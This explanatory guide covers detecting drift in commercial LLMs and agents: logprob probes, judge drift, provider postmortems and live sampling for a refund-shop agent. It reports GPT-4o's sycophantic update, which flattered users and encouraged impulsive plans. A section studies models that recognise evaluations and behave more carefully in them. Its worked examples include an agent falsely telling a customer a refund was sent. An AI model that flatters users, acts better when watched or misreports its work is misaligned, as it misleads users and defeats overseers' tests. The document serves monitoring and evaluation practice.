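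### Watching one token's probabilities

A full run of the test set costs $100 and measures the whole agent. A few words of output can be enough if the only question is whether the provider's model has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) presented an early method that compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary in two collections of generated text. It could tell models apart, but it used thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets generated with each OpenAI model.

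*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model from very little output. Before a model picks its next token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones, known as logprobs. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token of output, and recorded up to 20 logprobs. Retraining or compressing a model typically alters all its weights, so the logprobs usually shift even when the prompt is unrelated to the change.

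The values wobble between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches whose contents vary. The method therefore averages each token's logprob over many requests and measures how far the averages have moved:

S = average over all tokens of |old average − new average|

If one token moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another from −1.20 to −1.02, S is (0.12 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.15. A permutation test helps judge whether that is more than noise. It pools the old and new responses, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large.

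The researchers checked 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Their alarm rule compared each set of 24 readings with the 24 before it. It flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule ignored small changes that the method can detect in the laboratory.

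It still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, though at the average rate they would have had about six. No provider confirmed a change, so the 37 are strong statistical signals with unknown causes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to the researchers, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

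### Nearly tied tokens and behavioural fingerprints

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two tokens have almost exactly the same probability of coming first. At temperature zero a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model makes one token more likely than the other, and the less likely one stops appearing.

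To find such prompts, the researchers sent short random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. They recorded 50 reference answers for each of five prompts, then requested three answers per prompt in every later check. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 2 × (½)³ = 25% chance of giving the same one all three times. It will do so on all five prompts in about one of every 1,000 checks.

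The third approach uses far more requests. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests from one fixed set of prompts and convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. They calculate the energy distance for each prompt, which is twice the average distance between old and new answers, minus the average distance among the old answers and the average distance among the new ones. It is zero when both sets come from the same distribution. They accumulate evidence from one fingerprint to the next until it passes a threshold.

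| | Logprob tracking | B3IT | Behavioural fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Output text, at or near temperature zero | Output text |
| Preparation | None | Find tied prompts for each model | None; same prompts for every model |
| Requests per check | 1 | 15 | 800 |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year | $0.14 | $2.20 | Not reported |
| Sensitivity in controlled tests | AUROC 0.92 | AUROC 0.90 | Four of five kinds of change at the next check |

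Both costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. AUROC here measures how well a method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The two AUROC figures come from slightly different sets of small open models, so the gap between them means little. Both methods can detect a single step of further training. The fingerprints immediately detected a different model family, a new version, compression and new serving software, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature cut from 0.7 to 0.6. That test involved few examples, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

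In live use, B3IT monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model. A customer who had pinned the old name would have received the new model. The study chose inexpensive endpoints. The method won't work everywhere, because a later search of 131 endpoints found tied prompts on only 78%. Leshin and colleagues got an explanation from a provider, which is rarer. When their monitor flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

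A detected change doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. Parasail's customers may have noticed nothing, and one of the 37 logprob alarms probably reflected a superficial change in how a provider converted tokens to text. The probes test only the provider's model, so they wouldn't have caught the new lookup dropping items from order 7215, and they can't detect a careless prompt edit or an unfamiliar kind of customer request.

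The shop can best use a probe as a trigger, running the test set as soon as the probe raises an alarm instead of waiting for Monday. At 0.86 changes a year, five extra runs per change would cost about $430 a year. If the score drops and the probe has raised no alarm, that is also a reason to examine the shop's own changes first.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the idea of monitoring commercial models for drift widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

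Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable, but *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. In June GPT-4 had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and correct programs failed because the grader submitted the marks with the code. When the extra text was removed before grading in the revised paper, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

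The dispute over primes is less one-sided. The first version of the paper tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tested 500 composites, March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and June GPT-4 nearly always answered "composite". The 84% and 51% come from the revised paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites and still found a large drop in accuracy. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, many of which are even or divisible by 3 or 5. March GPT-4 wrote out its steps and could identify those as composite, while June GPT-4 usually answered in one word despite being told to reason step by step.

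A change in format can do as much damage as a loss of ability if other software reads the output. In another test by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered questions through an agent that expected replies in a set format. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March, partly because the agent couldn't parse correct answers, and 37.8% in June. If the shop's score suddenly drops, step five should include checking whether the failed answers are wrong or just formatted differently.

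The study compared two versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it couldn't show whether a model changes behind an unchanged name. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT over the same months and found that scores moved in steps, from March to April and from June to July, as they would if new versions had replaced old ones. The endpoint studies later found direct evidence of such changes, including the Mistral redirection. Kaplan cites tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same name, in which the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed.

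### How small a change a test can resolve

Chen and colleagues checked how often a single version disagreed with itself. When they gave GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, the March version changed its answers to 2.8% of questions and the June version to 7.0%, compared with 27% between the two versions. But according to Kaplan, none of these behavioural studies stated the smallest change it could have detected, so a finding of "no change" is hard to interpret.

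Kaplan's instrument, published in October 2026, reports the smallest detectable change for every comparison. With 30 questions, it could detect a drop of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For models that did so 85% or 63% of the time, the smallest detectable drop was between 6.5 and 11 points, because their answers varied more. Detecting a 5-point drop in those models would take 50 to 140 questions. With a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

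The language model that scored the answers contributed 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better scoring model. Kaplan didn't test provider updates, so the figures show how small a change such a test can detect but don't measure how far commercial models drift.

A biased judge did little harm in those comparisons because the same bias applied before and after the change and cancelled out. The bias no longer cancels out if the judge changes too.

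### When the judge drifts

The LLM judge that grades some of the shop's tasks usually runs on a provider's servers as well. If it becomes stricter, the agent's score falls even though the agent hasn't changed.

The shop can detect this by having its current judge regrade a fixed batch of human-graded runs every week. It already has such a batch, the 250 runs it used to validate the judge, and regrading them doesn't require running the agent. If 18 verdicts change from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass, McNemar's test gives (18 − 3)² ÷ 21 ≈ 10.7, well above the 3.84 threshold. Because the runs and the human grades are the same each week, the judge must have changed.

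*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this principle into a continuous monitor for judges that score live traffic. At regular intervals, the judge rescores one item from the human-graded batch, and the monitor places imaginary bets that the gap between the judge's score and the human grade has shifted. If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and a starting stake of 1 has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The monitor keeps two stakes, one bet on the judge becoming harsher and the other on it becoming more lenient, and raises an alarm if either reaches 40. This limits the total chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the monitor runs.

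If the batch raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set waiting period afterward, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another as the judge, the monitor correctly identified judge drift in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter scoring prompt, which also set off the main alarm, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 300 items. A standard significance test, repeated on every new observation, raised false alarms in 75% of streams without drift. If the judge and the product get worse together, the rule by design attributes the change only to the judge, so the shop would have to regrade the recent runs with a trusted judge to find the product's decline.

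Monitoring average scores can also miss a broken judge. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, so newer judges are not always harsher. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific assessment of each. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed. If that single score had happened to equal the old average, monitoring the average would not have revealed the problem.

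They recommend about 200 test calls before a new judge grades anything that matters, with a different response to each result:

- If the judge gives nearly everything the same score, don't use it.
- If it ranks items differently, beyond the variation between two runs of the old judge, rescore the old items with the new judge. No conversion formula can recover the new order.
- If it keeps the order but scores everything higher or lower, adjust the scale.

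The batch should resemble the work that the judge will grade. The new Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a batch that included constructed good and bad proposals, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary ones, a difference that could be chance. The new Mistral could still tell good code from bad, so it might have passed a test on someone else's material. The shop's batch should therefore consist of refund conversations, including some from recent weeks. If the shop adopts a new judge, it should regrade the saved baseline runs with that judge, so that the old and new points on the chart are comparable.

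## What a fixed test set misses and what live monitoring adds

Anthropic and OpenAI test far more than a refund shop could, yet both have published accounts of declines in quality that reached their customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults on the servers that run its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes in spring 2026 to Claude Code, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

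| Fault | Period | What users noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, and up to two weeks longer on some platforms | Worse answers, often several in a row | Corrected routing |
| Senseless words got a high probability | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Rollback |
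| The most probable word sometimes dropped out | About 25 August to 12 September 2025 | Poor answers with no clear pattern | Rollback, then a more exact method |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | The agent seemed less intelligent | Return to the old default |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices | Bug fix |
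| A prompt line limited message length | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Lower coding quality | Removal of the line |
| GPT-4o became too agreeable | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Flattery, support for anger and impulsive plans | Rollback |

### Faults on some of the servers

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a version of the model that accepts much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests in a conversation usually went to the same wrong server.

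Suppose a misrouted request is 50 percentage points less likely to succeed. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.008 × 50 = 0.4 points, which is less than one extra failure on the shop's 200 tasks. A single run of the set varies by about 1.9 points, so detecting that drop would take (2.8 × 1.9 ÷ 0.4)² ≈ 177 runs and cost $17,700. If 16% are misrouted, the drop is 8 points, and a run would set off the fixed-limit chart about three times in four, but only if it took place during the hour when the misrouting rate was that high.

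About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, so individual users were much more likely to encounter the fault than the 0.8% suggests. Even if the share had stayed at 0.8% and every request had been routed at random, a person who sent 45 requests, which a coding agent can do in an afternoon, would have had a 30% chance of reaching a wrong server.

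Two more faults began around 25 August. A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. The other fault was in the approximate method the servers used to find the most probable next tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong tokens. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

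Anthropic says its evaluations didn't show the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding agent that writes a corrupted line can read the resulting error and rewrite the line. The task then passes, and the extra steps are the only sign that anything went wrong. A team might notice this by tracking tool calls per completed task alongside the pass rate.

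The company says it also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its engineers normally release a change to a small group first, but this didn't expose the faults either. Privacy rules limited their access to the conversations in which users had received bad answers. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in load balancing.

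Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month. It has since built evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and it now checks for unexpected characters before deployment. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Unlike the other 2026 changes, the first one did show up in Anthropic's tests. Claude Code has a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. At the high setting, some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen, so the company made medium the default. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and although the company made the setting easier to find, most people kept the default.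 Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff".

More testing wouldn't have settled that decision. Agreeing in advance on how large a drop to accept for a gain in speed would have helped. So would looking at hard tasks separately, since the average can drop slightly when results on easy tasks stay the same and results on hard tasks get much worse.

The second change was meant to save users money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated on every later turn, and the agent kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning. The repeated deletions also made the servers reprocess text that they would otherwise have cached, which Anthropic believes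 is why some users' allowances ran out early.

This change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour never triggers the bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff, one of them even when they tried the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

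The third was a line in the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of tests showed no decline, so Anthropic released the line with a new model, Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed the lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

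The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or the margin of error. Removing the line took little effort, so the company didn't need strong proof before acting.

None of the three changes affected the models or the API through which other companies use them, so a probe of token probabilities would have found nothing. A fixed test set could have detected the problems only if it ran through Claude Code itself. Anthropic has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, and that it will run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it will add gradual releases and soak periods, in which a change stays in limited use before wider release.

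### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

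Automated tests and an A/B test had looked good. An A/B test gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results.

The A/B test was poorly suited to this fault. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more agreeable. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to help judge the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well. The refund agent could likewise do well on customer ratings, because the woman who read that $120 was on its way to her card would have given it a thumbs-up.

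OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to stopping a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B results look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. For some releases, it plans to have volunteers try the model early and comment on it.

### Conditions the test set doesn't reproduce

The shop's 200 tasks have gaps like these. Each task starts from a clean database and ends within minutes, so none would trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. The shop can add a task in which the customer replies after 90 minutes and another in which the ticket already holds three conversations. But it can add only conditions that somebody thinks of, and most of the failures in Wu's audit had causes nobody had thought to check.

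The test copy may also differ from the live shop in ways no one has listed. The live agent might have an experiment switched on for a tenth of customers, or a busier database that times out more often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) relays a complaint that Claude Code passes subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect, and that only detailed logs reveal this. Anthropic's account doesn't address the complaint. The shop can log the model, prompt version and settings used in every live run and compare them with those of the weekly test.

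Customers' requests also change. OpenAI raises this concern about WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people volunteered. Those people may have left out sensitive uses, and people's use of AI has changed since, so old conversations may not trigger the failures that occur today.

One remedy is to replay recent work. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, a new model continues real production conversations, after steps to protect privacy, and graders assess its replies before release. OpenAI considers this better for estimating which problems will occur in ordinary use, and purpose-built tests better for rare but severe ones. An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat. The shop would have to restore the order records as they stood at the time, and if the new agent asks a different question, the customer's recorded answer no longer fits.

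A fixed test set doesn't score some qualities, even when its requests are typical. Suppose a new model version starts to agree with angry customers that the shop cheats people. The refunds are still correct, the state checks pass, and the score stays at 180. Someone has to read the messages to notice the change, and then write a check for it.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from real work. If an agent takes more care when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it serves customers.

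*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) counted how often models remarked that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Models made this remark in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of production traffic. When models continued real conversations instead, the rates were at most 2.6 times those in production.

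Those figures come from safety tests, which may be easier for a model to recognize as tests than a refund request would be. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the task from clues in the environment. A high-stakes task can be enough to reveal a test, because a model could reasonably doubt that anyone would already trust it with such work. A refund request for a cracked kettle wouldn't raise that doubt, but the shop's test copy might contain environmental clues, such as a customer called "Test User" or a web address that includes "sandbox".

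Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show how often it recognises a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model called Beam that mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in deployment. The report notes that this doesn't prove Beam was unaware of being tested, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

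A second measure comes from showing the model a transcript and asking whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 deployment transcripts. The shop could do the same with 50 test runs and 50 live ones. A model that can't tell them apart will sort about 50 of the 100 correctly, so more than 60 would suggest that the test copy contains clues. The transcripts it sorts correctly may show which clues to remove.

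A high score still wouldn't show that the agent notices these clues when nobody asks, or that it acts on them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, examines whether apparent recognition might only be a reaction to the tests' format. It concludes that different benchmarks measure different aspects of recognition, so a result from one may not carry over to another.

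An agent's ability to recognise tests distorts a drift chart less when it is steady than when it changes. If the agent is always a little more careful in tests, the baseline and the later scores are too high by about the same amount, so a decline still shows. But if a new model version recognises tests more often than the old one, its extra care in the test could offset a real decline in live work, and the chart would stay flat.

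To check for this, the shop can take 100 live requests that a person has already graded, rebuild them in the test copy and run them again. If the agent got 90 right in live use and gets 98 right in the copy, the copy is easier than live use. The comparison can't show whether the cause is test recognition or another difference, such as a faster database, but either way the weekly score is too high.

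### Grading a random sample of live runs

Several methods watch the live work instead, and each has its own weakness.

| Method | Gap it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grading a random sample of live runs | Changed requests, unscored qualities, test recognition | Small samples miss rare faults |
| Test tasks sent through the live system | A test copy unlike production | They can move real money |
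| Gradual release | New faults, before they reach everyone | Reveals only what somebody measures |
| Later outcomes, such as reopened cases | Errors that nobody spotted at the time | Late, and open to other explanations |
| Measures of change in the requests | Changed requests | Can't show whether the agent handles the new ones badly |
| User reports | Faults that nobody expected | Omit errors that users don't notice |

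The field has no settled way to combine fixed test sets with live monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on three practitioner workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Drift falls mainly under functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended. Workshop participants reported trouble setting baselines, detecting decline and finding correct answers to compare live work with. They did not agree on an answer to "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" The report documents problems and opinions but doesn't test any method, so the shop can't learn from it which one works best.

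Grading live runs gives the most direct estimate. The shop draws 100 of the week's 920 finished requests at random, and a person checks each one against the order, the policy and the payment records. Suppose the person finds no silent failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a sample of 100 runs contains no silent failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For a larger sample of n runs, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so it takes about 300 runs without a silent failure to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 600 to rule out one above 0.5%.

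A shop that has a problem can still produce a clean sample. In the original week, 20 of the 920 finished requests (2.2%) are silently wrong, and about one in ten samples of 100 would contain none of them. The calculation also assumes that the person spots every silent failure in the sample. If they spot only half, 100 apparently clean runs are consistent with a silent failure rate of nearly 6%.

The shop could draw such a sample every week and raise an alarm at six silent failures. With 20 silent failures a week, it would get a false alarm about once every 65 weeks. In the worse week, with 60 silent failures among 960 finished requests, the chance of an alarm would be about 60%. The sample comes from real customers' requests, but its signal is noisier than the test set's and, at $4 a check, it costs $400 a week, four times as much as a run of the test set.

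A random sample is a poor way to find a fault that affects a small share of traffic. In the earlier example, where 0.8% of requests lose 50 points of success, the fault causes one extra failure in 250 requests. A sample of 100 has only a one-in-three chance of including at least one of these failures. If the shop knows which situations are unusual, it can check more of them. Suppose 50 conversations a week resume after a pause of more than an hour. A random sample would include about five of them, so the shop could check another 30 separately. It should exclude those extra results from the overall rate or give them less weight, because paused conversations would otherwise be overrepresented.

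All of this requires someone to read customers' conversations. Rao and colleagues quote workshop participants who were unsure how to review logs without invading privacy, and similar privacy limits slowed Anthropic's investigation in 2025. The shop can hide names and card numbers before anyone reads a run, and it can let only a few people see the sample.

### Tests in the live system and gradual release

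The shop could adapt Anthropic's plan to test on production systems. It would keep a few customer accounts with genuine orders for cheap items, and a program would ask the agent for refunds through the same page, servers and payment service that customers use. This test can reveal that the live order lookup has started to drop items, even when the test copy still runs the old lookup.

The accountants need a marker to exclude these test orders from the sales figures. It should sit in a field that the agent can't read, or the agent could recognise the test. The shop should also cap the amount the test accounts can receive, because the agent might refund $3,800 instead of $38. Running more of these tests still won't find rare faults quickly. If 0.8% of requests go to a bad server, 30 single-request tests would have about a 21% chance each day of reaching it, and a single failure among 30 would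 look like bad luck.

A gradual release limits the harm from a bad change. Suppose the shop gives the prompt that discourages handovers to 10% of its customers. Silent failures among them rise from 2% to 6%, but the extra cost is $480 a week instead of $4,800. To detect a change of that size 80% of the time, the shop has to grade this many runs of each version:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 370

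With 100 requests a week on the new prompt, this takes nearly four weeks and costs about $1,800 in extra failures. A full release would cost the shop $38,400 over eight weeks. The weekly live sample can supply most of the graded runs of the old version.

Giving the new prompt to half the customers would produce 370 runs in less than a week. The extra cost would be about the same, because it depends on the total number of customers who get the new prompt. The reason to start at 10% is that a change might be much worse than expected. If it sends every refund to the wrong card, starting at 10% lets the shop find out after ten refunds instead of fifty.

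Anthropic and OpenAI both released changes to small groups first and still missed the faults, because a limited release doesn't detect faults by itself. A manager at the shop who watched only the share of tickets closed as resolved would extend the release of the new prompt. A gradual release also has to last long enough for slow faults to appear, which is one reason for a soak period. For example, a twenty-minute trial can't reveal a bug that occurs only after an hour's pause.

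### Evidence that arrives later

The nightly comparison of the agent's messages with the payment records covers every live run. It would catch the missing coat refund on the first night, but not a refund that the agent shouldn't have made. An audit or a dispute may reveal such an error later, if anything does.

Reopened cases can reveal mistakes that customers discover themselves. Suppose half of the customers with a silent failure write again within a month. The shop would then get 10 reopened cases from a week with 20 silent failures, plus perhaps 30 that reopen for other reasons. After the prompt change, silent failures would lead to 30 reopened cases instead of 10, raising the total from 40 to 60. The shop would notice this rise, which is about three times the normal weekly variation. But the evidence would take up to a month to arrive, and by then the new prompt would have cost about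 $19,000. A bank that processes refunds slowly could also cause the same rise.

The shop can detect changed requests sooner because it doesn't need to know the right answers. It sorts each week's requests into types and adds up the changes:

shift = ½ × sum over types of |share now − share in the baseline|

| Type of request | Baseline | First week of January |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged item | 50% | 40% |
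| Customer changed their mind | 40% | 35% |
| Gift that somebody else paid for | 5% | 20% |
| Other | 5% | 5% |

The shift is ½ × (10 + 5 + 15 + 0) = 15 points, nearly all of it towards gifts. The agent may still handle gift requests well, so the shop's next step is to grade 50 of them and, if the agent gets many wrong, add more gift requests to the next version of the test set. The measure would not detect a change in the return policy alone.

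Logs can also show a change in how the agent works. During the Claude Code complaints, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that she found the agent increasingly edited code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms she reported fit the causes that Anthropic later described, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims. The shop could chart the share of refunds for which the agent first read the policy. If that share falls from 98% to 85%, something has changed, though a person must still check whether the refunds are wrong.

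User reports helped reveal all three published cases, and they don't require anyone to predict what might break. But they can be hard to interpret. Anthropic says early complaints in both its cases looked like normal variation in feedback. Participants in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys, or to answer only when unhappy. The shop can make reports more useful by attaching the model, prompt version and time to each one, and by marking every release on the chart of complaints. In August 2025, Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints to releases.

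User reports work best when users can judge the result, as programmers often can. InfoQ quotes a commenter who said that quality drops are obvious in interactive use, but that in automated pipelines "they're silent until 3 tasks downstream". Most refund customers are closer to the pipeline case, where errors go unnoticed at first.

### Public trackers of coding agents

Outsiders also run fixed test sets on commercial agents. MarginLab, a company that says it has no ties to model providers, built a daily tracker of Claude Code in response to Anthropic's 2025 account. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs 50 tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming jobs, in the command-line program that customers use. The threshold for a significant change is about 13.8 points over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 over 350 tasks and 2.3 over 1,400.

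At 50 tasks a day, those limits correspond to one day, one week and four weeks of results, and they would have been too wide to detect some of the spring 2026 faults. Suppose the limit on message length lowered the pass rate by three points during the four days it lasted. The weekly average would have fallen by at most 1.7 points and the four-week average by about 0.4. A tracker that starts each task in a new session would not have triggered the bug in paused sessions. The lower reasoning default lasted nearly five weeks, so the four-week average could have revealed it if it lowered the pass rate by more than 2.3 points and the tracker used the default setting.

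In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown measured how often Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex passed tasks from the same benchmark. Claude Code passed about 54% of tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52% in the latest result, while three versions of Codex stayed between 54% and 58%. This is weak evidence of a fault because Brown sells a service for switching between models, the article doesn't state how many tasks ran each day, and no provider has confirmed a cause.

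Brown's baseline for each model is the median of its first 14 days after release. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and the harmful prompt line on the same day, so a baseline that began then would include four days with the fault. If Anthropic had never found the fault, the lower score would have become the baseline. The shop faces the same risk when it sets a new baseline after a release, so someone should grade a live sample before accepting the new scores as normal.

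If the shop's score falls in the same week as a public tracker's score for the same model, the provider is a more likely cause. A steady tracker score is much weaker evidence that the provider isn't the cause, because the tracker's programming tasks don't test the shop's prompt or its order lookup.
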